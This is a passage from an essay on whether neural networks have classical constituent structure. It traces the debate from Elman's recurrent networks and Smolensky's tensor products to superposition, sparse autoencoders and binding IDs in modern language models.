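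In another experiment, Elman replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", in fresh sentences. Without further training, context alone was enough for "zog" to take the place of "man" in the tree. This is an easier test than Evans's, because "zog" appeared everywhere that "man" could, while Evans's speaker meets the new name in only one sentence.

Elman's vectors for "boy" were all similar, but no two were identical. Elman accepted that there might be a different representation of John for every context in which John occurs. He considered this an advantage because one vector could carry both a word's category and its particular use, though a classicist might see it as a failure of stable content. The vectors for "boy" at the start and end of a sentence also seemed to differ in the same way as those for "girl". If that difference were the same for every noun, it would be what is now called a feature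 direction. But Elman inferred the pattern from cluster trees, which show which vectors are close together but not the directions in which they differ.

### Grammar as a path

A cluster tree also leaves out the order in which a network passes through its states. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, studied that order in a similar network with 70 hidden units and a vocabulary of 23 items. The sentences now contained relative clauses, some nested. The network failed when trained on the full range of sentences from the start, but learned the task when Elman began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones.

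After "boys who Mary chases", the trained network predicted a verb. In a simple sentence "chases" needs an object after it, but here "boys" already fills that role. The network's prediction therefore depended on more than the last word or two. To find out how, Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, whether or not those directions line up with individual units.

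The direction with the second-largest variation tracked whether the main subject was singular or plural. Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy". Along this direction, the network's states for the two sentences separated at the first noun and stayed apart through the identical words "who boys chase". They came together at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer mattered. In another pair of directions, a relative clause followed roughly the same path as a main clause, but shifted to one side. Each further level of nesting shifted the path again, and the pattern degraded after about three levels.

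Elman's finding is the strongest evidence from the period that a network without built-in symbols could learn to process sentences according to their structure, but it is correlational. Elman did not change the network's position along the second component to see whether agreement would fail, as a researcher might now do with activation patching.

Elman presented the results as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He suggested that a word is a cue that moves the network from one state to another, whereas on the usual view a listener retrieves the word and builds it into a larger structure. On Elman's account, words are like the numbers dialled on a combination lock, which cause the lock to open but are not inside the open lock. By the strict rule, then, the words are not classical constituents of the final state. Smolensky and Tim van Gelder proposed that other networks have constituents in a weaker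 sense, but whether the words in Elman's network could be constituents in such a sense is a separate dispute.

### Do clusters explain or only describe?

In *Associative Engines* (1993), the philosopher Andy Clark considered whether an analysis made after training can explain what a network does. Classical researchers usually begin with a theory of the task and write a program to fit it, while connectionists often train a network first and look for the theory afterwards. A theory found this way may only redescribe the network's success. For example, a network does not use the tree that a researcher draws from a cluster analysis of it. Clark still thought that cluster analysis could be explanatory, because it can identify what networks with different weights have in common.

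Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith also pointed out that, although a researcher can see that NETtalk separates vowels from consonants, the network can use the distinction only to pronounce words. It could not, for instance, count the vowels in a sentence. But in a classical system, any process with access to a symbol can use it.

In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) describe a similar problem with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activation vectors. A powerful probe may itself learn to compute the property, in which case its success reflects the probe more than the network. Clustering avoids this risk because it uses no labels, but neither method shows that the network uses the information.

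Dennis Sanger's contribution analysis (1989) came closer to measuring use. As Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, explain, Sanger argued that neither a unit's activation nor its outgoing weight is very informative alone, because a large weight has little effect if the unit is barely active. For an output whose correct value is 0 or 1, the contribution of a hidden unit is

$$c_{ijk} = w_{jk}\,a_{ij}\,(2t_{ik} - 1)$$

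Here $a_{ij}$ is the activation of hidden unit $j$ on input $i$, $w_{jk}$ is its weight to output $k$, and $t_{ik}$ is the correct value of that output. The last factor is 1 or −1, so a positive contribution pushes the output towards the right answer. If the correct value is 1, a unit with an activation of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 0.45, more than the 0.3 from a unit with an activation of 0.1 and a weight of 3.

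Sanger applied this method to a small version of NETtalk to find which hidden units contributed to each output. Direct logit attribution, a common technique for transformers, uses the same idea. It multiplies what a component adds to the residual stream by the weights that turn the final vector into a score for a particular token. Both methods measure only a component's direct effect on the output and miss effects that pass through other components.

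Shultz and Elman extended Sanger's method to networks that add hidden units as they learn. They trained three networks on each of several problems, and the networks for a given problem made the same basic distinctions even when they had different numbers of hidden units. In one problem, the networks had to tell which of two interlocking spirals a point was on, and they represented each point much like its mirror image on the other spiral. Shultz and Elman suggested that this might be a form of systematicity. They proposed to test whether a network learns a point and its mirror image at about the same time, but did not report doing so. Even a positive result would have shown only that a network can be systematic, which classicists already accept.

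### Can a network store one belief at a time?

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that if a certain kind of network is the right model of human memory, then people have no beliefs as we ordinarily understand them. They based this conclusion on how such networks store information.

Their argument depends on an assumption they call propositional modularity, that beliefs are separate states that have meanings and can each cause behaviour. In their example, Alice has two reasons to go to the office. She wants to send some e-mail and believes she can do it there, and she wants to speak to her research assistant and believes he will be there. We ordinarily suppose that she might have both reasons but go for only one of them. That makes sense only if one belief can cause her to go without the other contributing.

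Ramsey, Stich and Garon then trained a network with 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit to judge 16 statements such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have scales". It learned all 16 and also correctly judged two new statements, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales". But no single unit or weight stored the information that dogs have fur. Every weight helped to store many statements, so the researchers thought it made no sense to ask which stored statement had caused a particular answer. They trained a second network on the same statements plus one more, and its weights were different throughout. The two networks seemed to have nothing in common that could count as the belief that dogs have fur.

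Clark replied that this comparison was made at the wrong level. Networks with different weights can still have similar clusters, as different versions of NETtalk did, and a belief might correspond to something at the level of the clusters. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had anticipated part of this reply, objecting that an activation pattern lasts only while the network processes an input, whereas Alice keeps her beliefs when she is asleep.

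Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel (1994) argued that representations stored together need not act as causes together. They constructed a counterexample in which the same connections encode several representations, but not all of these are causally active at once. If they are right, a network can store its beliefs together even when only one of them causes a given output. Dennett's account of belief supports another response, since it treats beliefs as patterns in a system's behavior and doesn't require a separate internal part for each one.

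The dispute has returned with language models. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the weights of a single layer so that a model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, which suggests that models might store facts fairly separately after all. But Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the layer where a tracing method located a fact poorly predicted which layer was best to edit. A successful edit therefore does not show that the fact was stored in its own place in the network.

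Propositional modularity is also different from classicism. A network with one indivisible unit for each fact would have modular beliefs but no constituent structure. If Ramsey, Stich and Garon's result generalised, it would count against finding a separate part of the network for every fact, but it would not settle whether active representations have constituents.

### Comparing meanings by comparing distances

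It is hard to say whether two networks with different weights and different units represent the same thing. In *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), Paul Churchland proposed that a concept's meaning lies in its position in activation space, close to similar concepts and far from different ones. Philosophers call this view state-space semantics, and it does not require symbols.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that positions in two spaces are comparable only if the spaces have the same dimensions. Checking this would require knowing that a dimension in one network means the same as a dimension in the other, but sameness of meaning was what the theory was supposed to explain.

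In *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000), Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell proposed a way to compare networks without matching their dimensions. They gave two networks the same inputs, measured the distance between every pair of hidden vectors within each network, and calculated the correlation between the two lists of distances. Suppose the distances between red and orange, orange and blue, and red and blue are 1, 4 and 5 in one network and 2, 8 and 10 in another. The lists are perfectly correlated, even if the networks have different numbers of units. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to name colours from measurements of reflected light, and found that the distances were highly correlated across networks with different input codes and different numbers of hidden units. Neuroscientists and AI researchers now use the same approach, called representational similarity analysis, to compare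 brains with networks and networks with each other.

The method answers the objection about dimensions but not the question about meaning. In Hinton's example, the English and Italian family trees have the same shape, so a network trained only on the English family could have exactly the same distances as one trained only on the Italian family, though they would represent different people. Laakso and Cottrell knew which vectors to compare because they knew which inputs had produced them. The geometry shows that two systems organise their inputs in the same way, but something else has to determine what the inputs are about.

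### What small networks could not show

Early researchers knew roughly what to look for, and they did not have to find and label millions of features. A person can check a unit against 24 relatives, or a cluster tree against 29 familiar words, and recognise a sensible category on sight. But Rosenberg was already warning in 1987 that nobody could read a network with hundreds of hidden units by eye.

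These networks were also too small to reveal much about superposition. NETtalk had 80 hidden units for 79 pairings of letters and sounds, and Elman's first network had 150 for 29 words, so neither was obviously short of dimensions for the categories researchers examined. NETtalk's units were polysemantic anyway, so a unit can have several meanings without a shortage of dimensions. Polysemantic neurons in a modern network are therefore not enough to show superposition.

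Tests of systematicity also needed to be larger. Hinton held back four facts from training. Elman tested new sentences, but they used familiar words that could appear in many positions during training. Robert Hadley argued in 1994 that connectionists should test whether a network trained on a noun only as a subject can handle it as an object. With a vocabulary of eight nouns, training can cover nearly every combination, so a network's success is weak evidence that it represents the noun separately from its role.

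## Does a sum of feature directions contain its parts as symbols?

A network can represent a noun separately from its role by using one vector for the noun and another for the role, combining the two, and adding up the results for the whole sentence. Connectionists proposed this in the 1980s as a way to have structure without classical symbols, and interpretability researchers now describe activation vectors as sums of feature directions. But different parts can have the same sum. The number 7 could have come from 3 and 4 or from 5 and 2, and it contains neither pair. Vectors hold more information than single numbers, but philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to make the vectors in a sum its constituents.

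### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a small network can store more features than it has dimensions, which is what interpretability researchers mean by superposition. Suppose a network has two dimensions and three features to represent. It can point their directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

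If only A is present, the vector is (1, 0). Its dot product with each direction gives readings of 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. A ReLU sets the false readings for B and C, called interference, to zero, so the network recovers A perfectly. If A and B are both present, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each read 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are present, their directions cancel out, and the network can't distinguish this input from an empty one.

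The arrangement is more useful when features rarely occur together. If each of the three features is independently present in half of all inputs, two or more will occur together in half of the inputs. If each is present in only 5% of inputs, two or more will occur together in less than 1%. Features that are absent from most inputs are called sparse. In a space with thousands of dimensions, directions can also be much closer to perpendicular than these three are, so any two interfere only slightly.

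Elhage and colleagues tested this with synthetic features. Each input was a list of 20 feature values, each zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network was trained to compress the list to five numbers and then reconstruct it, with errors on more important features penalized more heavily. A version without a ReLU always stored the five most important features and dropped the rest. The version with a ReLU did the same when features were rarely zero, but stored more of them as they became sparser (more often zero). It first added less important features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, then used other arrangements as it stored more.

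The researchers knew what the network was storing because they had invented the features. Nobody has this advantage with a language model, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results would generalise. They hypothesised that real networks noisily simulate much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron, though other researchers doubt that neurons are in superposition at all. If the hypothesis is right, interference also complicates the study of circuits. A later layer that reads A's direction picks up some of B and C too, so the weights seem to connect unrelated features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider this a central problem for describing a model's circuits in general and not just on one input.

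The three-feature example also shows that a vector may not determine its parts. A at half strength gives the vector (0.5, 0), and so does A at full strength with B and C at half strength. The network reads both as A alone. If features are sparse, this reading is nearly always correct because features rarely occur together, but that is a fact about the inputs that the vector does not contain.

### An older meaning of superposition

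Connectionists used the word "superposition" differently. In "What is the 'D' in 'PDP'?" (1991), Tim van Gelder asked what makes a representation distributed (PDP, or parallel distributed processing, was another name for connectionism). LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* summarises his answer as superposition. Two items are superposed to the extent that the same resources represent both. In the extreme case, every unit or weight that helps represent one also helps represent the other. Spreading a representation over many units isn't enough to make it distributed in this sense, since a mental image might be spread over much of the brain and still be a classical representation.

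Features can be superposed in van Gelder's sense without outnumbering the dimensions. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) each use both units, but don't interfere because they are at right angles. A Hopfield network, an early model of memory, also stores all its memories in the same weights. Yet by an estimate in LibreTexts, a network with 100 units can hold only about 18 memories.

Van Gelder used superposition to distinguish distributed representations from symbols that each have their own place. Interpretability researchers use it to explain why a network's parts are hard to see, and they train SAEs to recover those parts. Both accounts can be true of the same vector, because features can share all their units and still be read separately. Sharing resources doesn't rule out classicism either, since some classical models also describe many concepts with the same stock of features,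 according to LibreTexts.

### Coffee, with and without the cup

Paul Smolensky thought that a distributed representation could have approximate constituents. In *The Constituent Structure of Connectionist Mental States*, a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, he imagined a network that represents a cup of coffee with microfeatures such as *upright container*, *hot liquid*, *burnt odour* and *brown liquid touching porcelain*. If we take away the microfeatures of an empty cup, the rest represents coffee only as it appears in a cup. If we instead start with the representation of a can of coffee and take away the can, the rest represents dry granules. Smolensky concluded that the network has a family of similar patterns for coffee rather than a single symbol.

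This gives up the classical requirement of stable content. It also conflicts with the hope that each feature has one direction, although interpretability researchers find directions by the same kind of subtraction. Elhage and colleagues mention a well-known result for word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". This works only if the difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen". Smolensky's coffee example doesn't meet this condition, because subtracting the cup leaves a different vector for coffee than subtracting the can.

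### Binding a filler to a role

Even if every concept had one stable direction, adding the directions would not solve the problem of binding concepts to their roles. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, traces the problem to anchoring, which means tying each concept to its own units. A network with anchored concepts can combine them only by activating all of their units at once, which loses their roles. A fixed feature direction anchors its concept in the same way, so adding directions also loses the roles.

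Smolensky's solution was the tensor product, which Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, offered as a general method for representing which value goes with which variable. Each item is a filler, each position is a role, and both have vectors. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every number in one vector by every number in the other, and to represent the whole structure, we add up the results:

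$$\mathbf{s} = \sum_i \mathbf{f}_i \otimes \mathbf{r}_i$$

For example, let John be (5, 5) and Mary (5, −5), and let the subject role be (0.6, 0.8) and the object role (0.8, −0.6). We leave out the verb, which would need a third role.

| What the vector represents | Calculation | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| John as subject | 0.6 × John, then 0.8 × John | (3, 3, 4, 4) |
| Mary as object | 0.8 × Mary, then −0.6 × Mary | (4, −4, −3, 3) |
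| John loves Mary | Sum of the two rows above | (7, −1, 1, 7) |

The same procedure gives (7, 1, 1, −7) for "Mary loves John", so the two sentences have different vectors. To find the subject of "John loves Mary", we use a step called unbinding. We multiply the first pair of numbers in its vector by 0.6 and the second pair by 0.8, then add the results. This gives 0.6 × (7, −1) + 0.8 × (1, 7) = (5, 5), which is the vector for John. Using 0.8 and −0.6 instead gives (5, −5), the vector for the object, Mary.

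Unbinding works perfectly as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If three roles shared two dimensions, as A, B and C do above, unbinding the subject would return the subject minus half of each of the other two fillers. Structures can be nested, since the vector for "loves Mary" can itself be a filler in the role of predicate. But with 100 numbers for each filler and role, a simple binding has 10,000 numbers, and binding the result to another role gives a million.

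A tensor product is also a sum of feature directions, such as (3, 3, 4, 4) for *John-as-subject* and (4, 4, −3, −3) for *John-as-object*. These two directions are at right angles, and an SAE might find both without showing that they have anything in common. But unbinding each with its own role gives the same vector for John, so they share a filler, whereas the primitive features in the first section's example shared only the spelling of their labels. To find the shared filler, a researcher would have to compare the directions with one another.

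### Can an absent part be a cause?

Fodor and McLaughlin argued in 1990 that this is still not constituent structure. The vector (7, −1, 1, 7) can occur in a network without John's vector, (5, 5), occurring anywhere, so John's vector fails their test for a classical constituent. If it doesn't occur, it can't affect what the network does next, and processing can't respond to the structure of the sentence. Aydede reports that they also accused Smolensky of confusing having structure with representing it. For example, the phrase "a sentence with three words" represents a three-word sentence but has five words itself.

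Van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, accepted that distinction but denied that it was a problem, under the slogan "representations of structure need not be structured representations". Classical systems use concatenative composition, which joins symbols into expressions and leaves them intact. In functional composition, the parts need not survive, as long as there are general and reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and recovering them.

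Van Gelder's example is Gödel numbering, which logicians use to code formulas as numbers. If the code for "not" is 3 and the code for "P" is 5, then the code for "not P" is 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. Factorising 1944 recovers 3 and 5 as exponents, but neither numeral appears in "1944". As van Gelder remarks, every 5 has a flat top, and nothing in "1944" does. A machine that detected 5s by their flat tops would therefore miss the 5 that 1944 encodes.

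Recovering the parts does not answer Fodor and McLaughlin's objection, however. They deny that a process could respond to the structure of the sum directly. If a network has to unpack a vector into John and Mary before doing anything with them, its later processing operates on the unpacked symbols, and the vector serves only as storage.

The tensor product above shows that an operation can swap subject and object without producing either name's vector on its own. The operation replaces the first pair of numbers in the vector for "John loves Mary" with 0.96 times that pair plus 0.28 times the second pair. It replaces the second pair with 0.28 times the original first pair minus 0.96 times the original second pair. The result is (7, 1, 1, −7), which represents "Mary loves John". The same four weights work for any fillers, including names that the network has never processed. The weights come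 from the role vectors, so the operation depends on how the sum was built.

Chalmers had trained networks to do something similar in 1990. One network, of a type called RAAM that Jordan Pollack had designed, learned to compress sentences into 13 numbers and decompress them. With five possible words in each position, there were 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and 125 passive ones, such as "Michael is loved by John". A second network learned from 75 pairs to convert the 13 numbers for an active sentence directly into the 13 numbers for its passive. It converted all of the other 50 correctly, and a network trained in the opposite direction did equally well.

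Chalmers presented this as a counterexample to Fodor and McLaughlin, and it does show that a network can learn to process compressed structures without a separate unpacking stage. But it was an easy test of systematicity, because the RAAM had already learned to encode all 250 sentences, which left only the conversion as new, and every sentence had one of two forms. The outputs also don't show whether the hidden units of the network doing the conversion separated the subject from the object.

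Aydede noted that Fodor and McLaughlin gave little argument for their causal claim beyond asking how else a process could respond to structure. The swap demonstrates another way for at least one operation, but it doesn't show that the method works for structures of every depth. Van Gelder himself thought the best case for classicism was that such methods might prove unworkable for the full complexity of human thought, and he said connectionists had barely begun to develop them.

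Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that networks can be systematic but don't have to be, so they can't explain why systematicity is a law of thought. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replies that this is true of networks in general but false of tensor product networks, which can put any filler in any role. Chalmers adds that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and that a theory has to explain only why normal development produces a systematic one. The objection is about explaining human thought, and a particular trained network could have constituents even if no law guaranteed them.

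### Constituents or coordinates

Interpretability researchers can read a feature direction from a network's activations, remove it, or amplify it, which is called steering. In the tensor product example, we can subtract *John-as-subject* and add *Bill-as-subject*, where Bill is (10, 0). The vector becomes (10, −4, 5, 3). Unbinding the subject now gives Bill, and unbinding the object still gives Mary. If a trained network then behaved as though Bill loved Mary, we might describe the edit as replacing one symbol with another.

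Successfully reading a direction is weak evidence that the sum contains that part as a symbol. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) discusses a code from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe in which each combination of colour and shape has its own neuron. A simple probe could detect red perfectly by adding up the activations of the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on. Yet Olah doesn't think a network with this code has a feature for red.

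Steering is better evidence, because it shows that changing the vector along a direction changes what the network does. But changing a coordinate can also have predictable effects, even when the coordinate is not a symbol. We can describe a ship's position as 3 kilometres north and 4 kilometres east of a harbour, and predict what happens if it moves another kilometre north. The position does not contain a symbol for north, and a navigator could use other axes equally well. Fodor and McLaughlin raised the same problem for tensor products, because any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways. If every possible component counted as a constituent, (7, −1, 1, 7) would contain the vector for John, half that vector and countless meaningless vectors.

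Guarini answers that the network's wiring determines the right division. A classical machine also has to be built to divide "Jack loves Jill" at the spaces and not into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". This is a good answer for a network that Smolensky designed, because he chose the roles. In a trained network, nobody chose the roles, so researchers have to find out which division the later layers use, and separately trained SAEs can suggest different ones. The best evidence would be a later component that responds to the subject and ignores the object, even when researchers insert names that were never subjects in training. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that reading a vector with a linear probe is mathematically the same as unbinding, so a layer's weights could perform unbinding in one step. They also found that tensor products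 approximate the activation vectors of several trained networks.

If we found such a component, we would still have to decide whether the subject's vector was tokened. The strict rule gives an odd answer here. Suppose we change the subject role to (1, 0) and the object role to (0, 1). "John loves Mary" becomes (5, 5, 5, −5), with John's two numbers followed by Mary's, and the strict rule is satisfied. But this is the earlier vector seen from rotated axes. Elhage and colleagues explain that in a space such as that of word vectors, one can transform all the vectors and reverse the transformation in the weights that read them, and the model will compute exactly the same thing. Whether John's numbers appear separately could then depend on a choice of axes that makes no difference to the computation. (Neurons are different, because a ReLU acts on each one separately.)

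A classicist could reasonably amend the rule so that a part counts as tokened if it has its own set of dimensions, even if these don't line up with the coordinate axes. Fodor and Pylyshyn already allowed the parts of a symbol to be properties of a brain state as well as pieces of it. By the amended rule, (7, −1, 1, 7) contains John as subject, because the two roles are at right angles and each has its own two dimensions. A representation can then be superposed in van Gelder's sense and still have constituents.

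Under superposition in Elhage's sense, a vector may not determine its parts. None of the three features in the plane has a dimension to itself, and the vector (0.5, 0) fits two different sets of parts. The network can still identify the correct set, but the vector doesn't guarantee that it will. The more networks rely on this kind of superposition, the less their features resemble classical constituents, even if an SAE lists them neatly.

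### Room for combinations

Olah's note gives another reason why superposition and classical structure are hard to combine. Four binary neurons have 16 possible states. They can represent four features that combine freely, such as *red*, *large*, *striped* and *square*, or 16 unrelated objects one at a time. Olah calls the first strategy composition and the second superposition, and argues that they compete for the same states. A network can use both if only a few of its features occur together, since the combinations that never occur leave states free for other features.

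Classicists need parts that combine freely, including in new combinations, but superposition works because most combinations are rare. A network could use superposition and still allow some free combination if it kept a small number of roles and common fillers well separated and stored its rarer features in overlapping directions. Some of its activity would then be closer to that of a classical system than the rest.

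Interference also affects whether such a network would merely implement a classical system. By Guarini's definition, it would do so only if the symbolic description were complete and precise, as a Fortran program completely describes what the computer running it will do. Smolensky argued that in many networks only the description of individual units is complete, and the description in terms of representations is approximate. In the three-feature network, for instance, explaining why A and B each read 0.5 requires knowing the angle between their directions as well as the fact that both are present. Fodor and McLaughlin replied that chemistry is less precise than quantum mechanics but no less legitimate. Guarini responded that a classical system should be different, because its symbolic description is complete if the hardware works properly.

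### A language of thought without digital symbols

In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini takes a position between the two sides by separating the claim that some thought is language-like from the claim that it runs on digital symbols. A language-like system needs constituents that act as subjects and predicates, and ways to combine them into simple and then complex sentences. Classical versions of the hypothesis add that both the representations and the computations are digital, as in an ordinary computer. Piccinini argues that neuroscientific evidence rules this out for brains and supports a non-classical language of thought instead. On this view, some neural representations mirror part of the structure of natural language, and ordinary neural processes operate on them and respond to syntax along with many other features.

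Piccinini's claim covers much less of the mind than Fodor's did, since it applies only to human thought that supports or depends on natural language. Piccinini doesn't offer a detailed model of how such thought works, and because his argument is about brains, it can't establish what a transformer does. But it raises a possibility that the dispute over tokening tends to obscure, which is that a network could bind graded vectors to roles and process them according to those roles. Unlike a classical symbol, which is either present or absent, a direction can be present at strength 0.3 or 0.7, and its effects can depend on what else is in the vector.

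Aydede would call such a network classical and Piccinini would not, even if they agreed on every fact about how it worked. For both, a plain sum of directions for John, loving and Mary would not be enough. The network would also have to represent who loves whom, in a form that its later layers use.

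## How do trained networks represent who did what to whom?

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three words. If a network gave each word one fixed vector and added the vectors up, both sentences would have the same sum, because addition ignores order. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call this kind of representation a "bag of features" and point out that it can't distinguish a duck perched on a capybara from a capybara perched on a duck. Language models can usually tell such cases apart, so they must represent more than which features are present. It is less clear whether this extra information amounts to structure in the classicists' sense.

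### Ways to combine vectors without losing the order

A network could keep track of roles by changing each word's vector to suit its role before adding it to the others. Wattenberg and Viégas call this matrix binding, because the change consists of multiplying the vector by a matrix (a grid of numbers). If $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector for the biter and $\mathbf{y}$ the vector for the bitten, the combined vector is

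$$\mathbf{r} = A\mathbf{x} + B\mathbf{y}$$

with one matrix for each role. Let dog be (2, 1) and man (1, 3), and leave out the verb. A plain sum gives (3, 4) for both sentences. Now suppose that A leaves a vector unchanged and B gives it a quarter turn, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). "Dog bites man" is then (2, 1) + (−3, 1) = (−1, 2), and "man bites dog" is (1, 3) + (−1, 2) = (0, 5). Two dimensions are too few to recover the words reliably. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the transformed vectors can be nearly at right angles to the originals, so later layers could read each role separately. Attention heads do something similar, since each head multiplies what it copies by its own matrix.

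Smolensky's tensor products are closely related to matrix binding. If a network has a fixed set of roles and compresses the tensor product linearly to fit its vectors, the result is matrix binding with one matrix per role. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss the two methods separately and found mixed evidence that trained networks use tensor products. One study of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, was largely negative, while another study found signs of tensor products in recurrent networks.

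A transformer keeps a separate vector for every word, so it can instead leave "dog" and "man" at their own positions and add information about how they are related. This information could be a pointer, which gives the position of the related word, or an identifier that related words share.

Matrix binding would make features harder to catalogue. An SAE would probably list dog as biter and dog as bitten separately, as it might the two directions for John in a tensor product. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features, and think they could also make models harder to steer. For example, if each word's vector includes a transformed copy of the previous word's features, a probe could detect toxic text accurately from that copy. But removing the copy would do little to make the model's output less toxic if the model predicts the next word mainly from the current word's features.

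### Fitting tensor products to trained networks

Zhang and McCoy tested whether a tensor product formula could reproduce a network's vectors. They began with small recurrent networks that read six symbols from a vocabulary of 20, compressed them into one vector, and then either copied or reversed the sequence. For each network, they trained an encoder to match the network's own vector as closely as possible. The encoder received the symbols and their positions, learned a vector for each symbol and each position, combined these vectors into a tensor product, and applied a linear transformation.

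They then gave the encoder's vector to the second half of the network in place of the real one. Across three types of recurrent network and both tasks, the output was still correct 99.97% of the time. The encoder accounted for about 94% of the variation in the real vectors (R² = 0.94), so the part it missed hardly affected the output.

Zhang and McCoy tested larger models on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and 5 verbs. They studied the vector at the full stop, where earlier work had found that language models gather the content of a sentence. R² was above 0.60 for all three language models and above 0.90 for three embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit is weaker for the language models because their full-stop vectors were not trained to summarise sentences.

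They also used the formula to explain why several interpretability methods work:

- **Analogies.** Replacing 1 with 5 in the second position should change the vector by the same amount in any sequence. The vector for 2 1 7, minus that for 3 1 0, plus that for 3 5 0, should therefore be close to the vector for 2 5 7. In the recurrent networks, the closest match was the right sequence 99.2% of the time.
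- **Linear probes.** A probe for the subject unbinds the subject role. Zhang and McCoy calculated probes for different roles from a single set of word vectors, and these largely matched the accuracy of probes trained in the usual way.
- **Sparse autoencoders.** They constructed SAEs with one latent for each word in each role, which reconstructed the models' vectors with an average R² of 0.96.
- **Activation patching.** To make a model treat the linguist as the subject instead of the actor, they calculated the difference between the two bindings and added it to the activation. Across layers and positions, the effects were almost identical to those of ordinary patching, with correlations above 0.999 in all three language models.

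This is a striking result for one formula, but the researchers supplied much of the structure. They specified the roles and fillers by hand, and every sentence had the same form, so "subject" could equally have meant "second word". A good fit also doesn't show that the network represents John the same way when he is the subject and when he is the object. A list of unrelated vectors, one for each word in each role, could match the data at least as well, because the tensor product formula only constrains what those vectors can be. Such a list would amount to a set of primitive features like *John-as-subject* and *John-as-object*.

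The patching experiment has a similar weakness. The model had to complete texts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the". It could have done so correctly without representing who saw whom, by choosing the occupation that had appeared only once.

New combinations are a better test. If the encoder never sees "scientist" as a subject in training, it can predict the network's vector for a sentence about a scientist who helps someone only if the network builds that vector systematically from the word and the role. Encoders succeeded at tests of this kind in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) and in a smaller exploratory experiment by Zhang and McCoy. This is good evidence that the network doesn't just store a list of unrelated vectors. However, those sentences were left out only of the encoder's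 training, so the network itself may have encountered "scientist" as a subject.

McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, also edited a model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" from the role of subject's adjective to the role of object's adjective. The model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". A bag of features would be the same before and after this edit, so the model must have been using the word's role. The team found tensor product structure in seven language models and studied one of them in detail on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

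### Matching names to countries

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models short texts stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lived in. To answer, a model has to keep track of which person goes with which country. Feng and Steinhardt found that models do this by attaching something like a shared number to each person and the matching country.

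They proposed that the model marks its representations of Alice and France with the same binding ID by adding a vector to each, and marks those of Bob and Thailand with a different ID. The vector for an ID can differ between names and countries, as long as the model can match the two. When the question mentions Bob, the model looks up the country whose ID matches Bob's.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt needed to change the IDs without changing the names or countries. They averaged the activations for the first name and for the second over many texts, and subtracted one average from the other. Since the texts used many different names, the difference should mostly reflect the ID. They did the same for countries. They could then swap the IDs within a text by adding and subtracting these differences. The table shows how often a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters still gave the answer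 that fitted the original text, after a correction for its general preference for some answers.

| IDs swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The two countries' | 0% | 3% |
| The two names' | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one pair of IDs made the model match each person with the wrong country, and swapping both pairs restored the original matches. When Feng and Steinhardt made the same changes with random vectors, accuracy stayed at 97% or higher. In another experiment, they altered the model's position codes so that it processed the two names, or the two countries, as though they had swapped places. The answers hardly changed, which suggests that the IDs are more than records of the words' positions.

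Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model from two families, and IDs from one task also worked in others. But on one question-answering task, the models relied on a different mechanism. The capitals task also can't show how a model represents who loves whom in "John loves Mary". Matching Alice with France is enough in the capitals task because a person can't be a country. John and Mary could each fill either role, so an ID that only grouped them together would not specify who loves whom.

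Binding IDs are difficult for methods that label features by their content. Wattenberg and Viégas explain that the IDs in a text might be effectively random, as long as they are far enough apart to be distinguished. Like Smith's loop counter, an ID has a clear function but corresponds to nothing in the input that could label it. An SAE might miss it, even though the model's answer depends on it.

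### Longer lists and chains of variables

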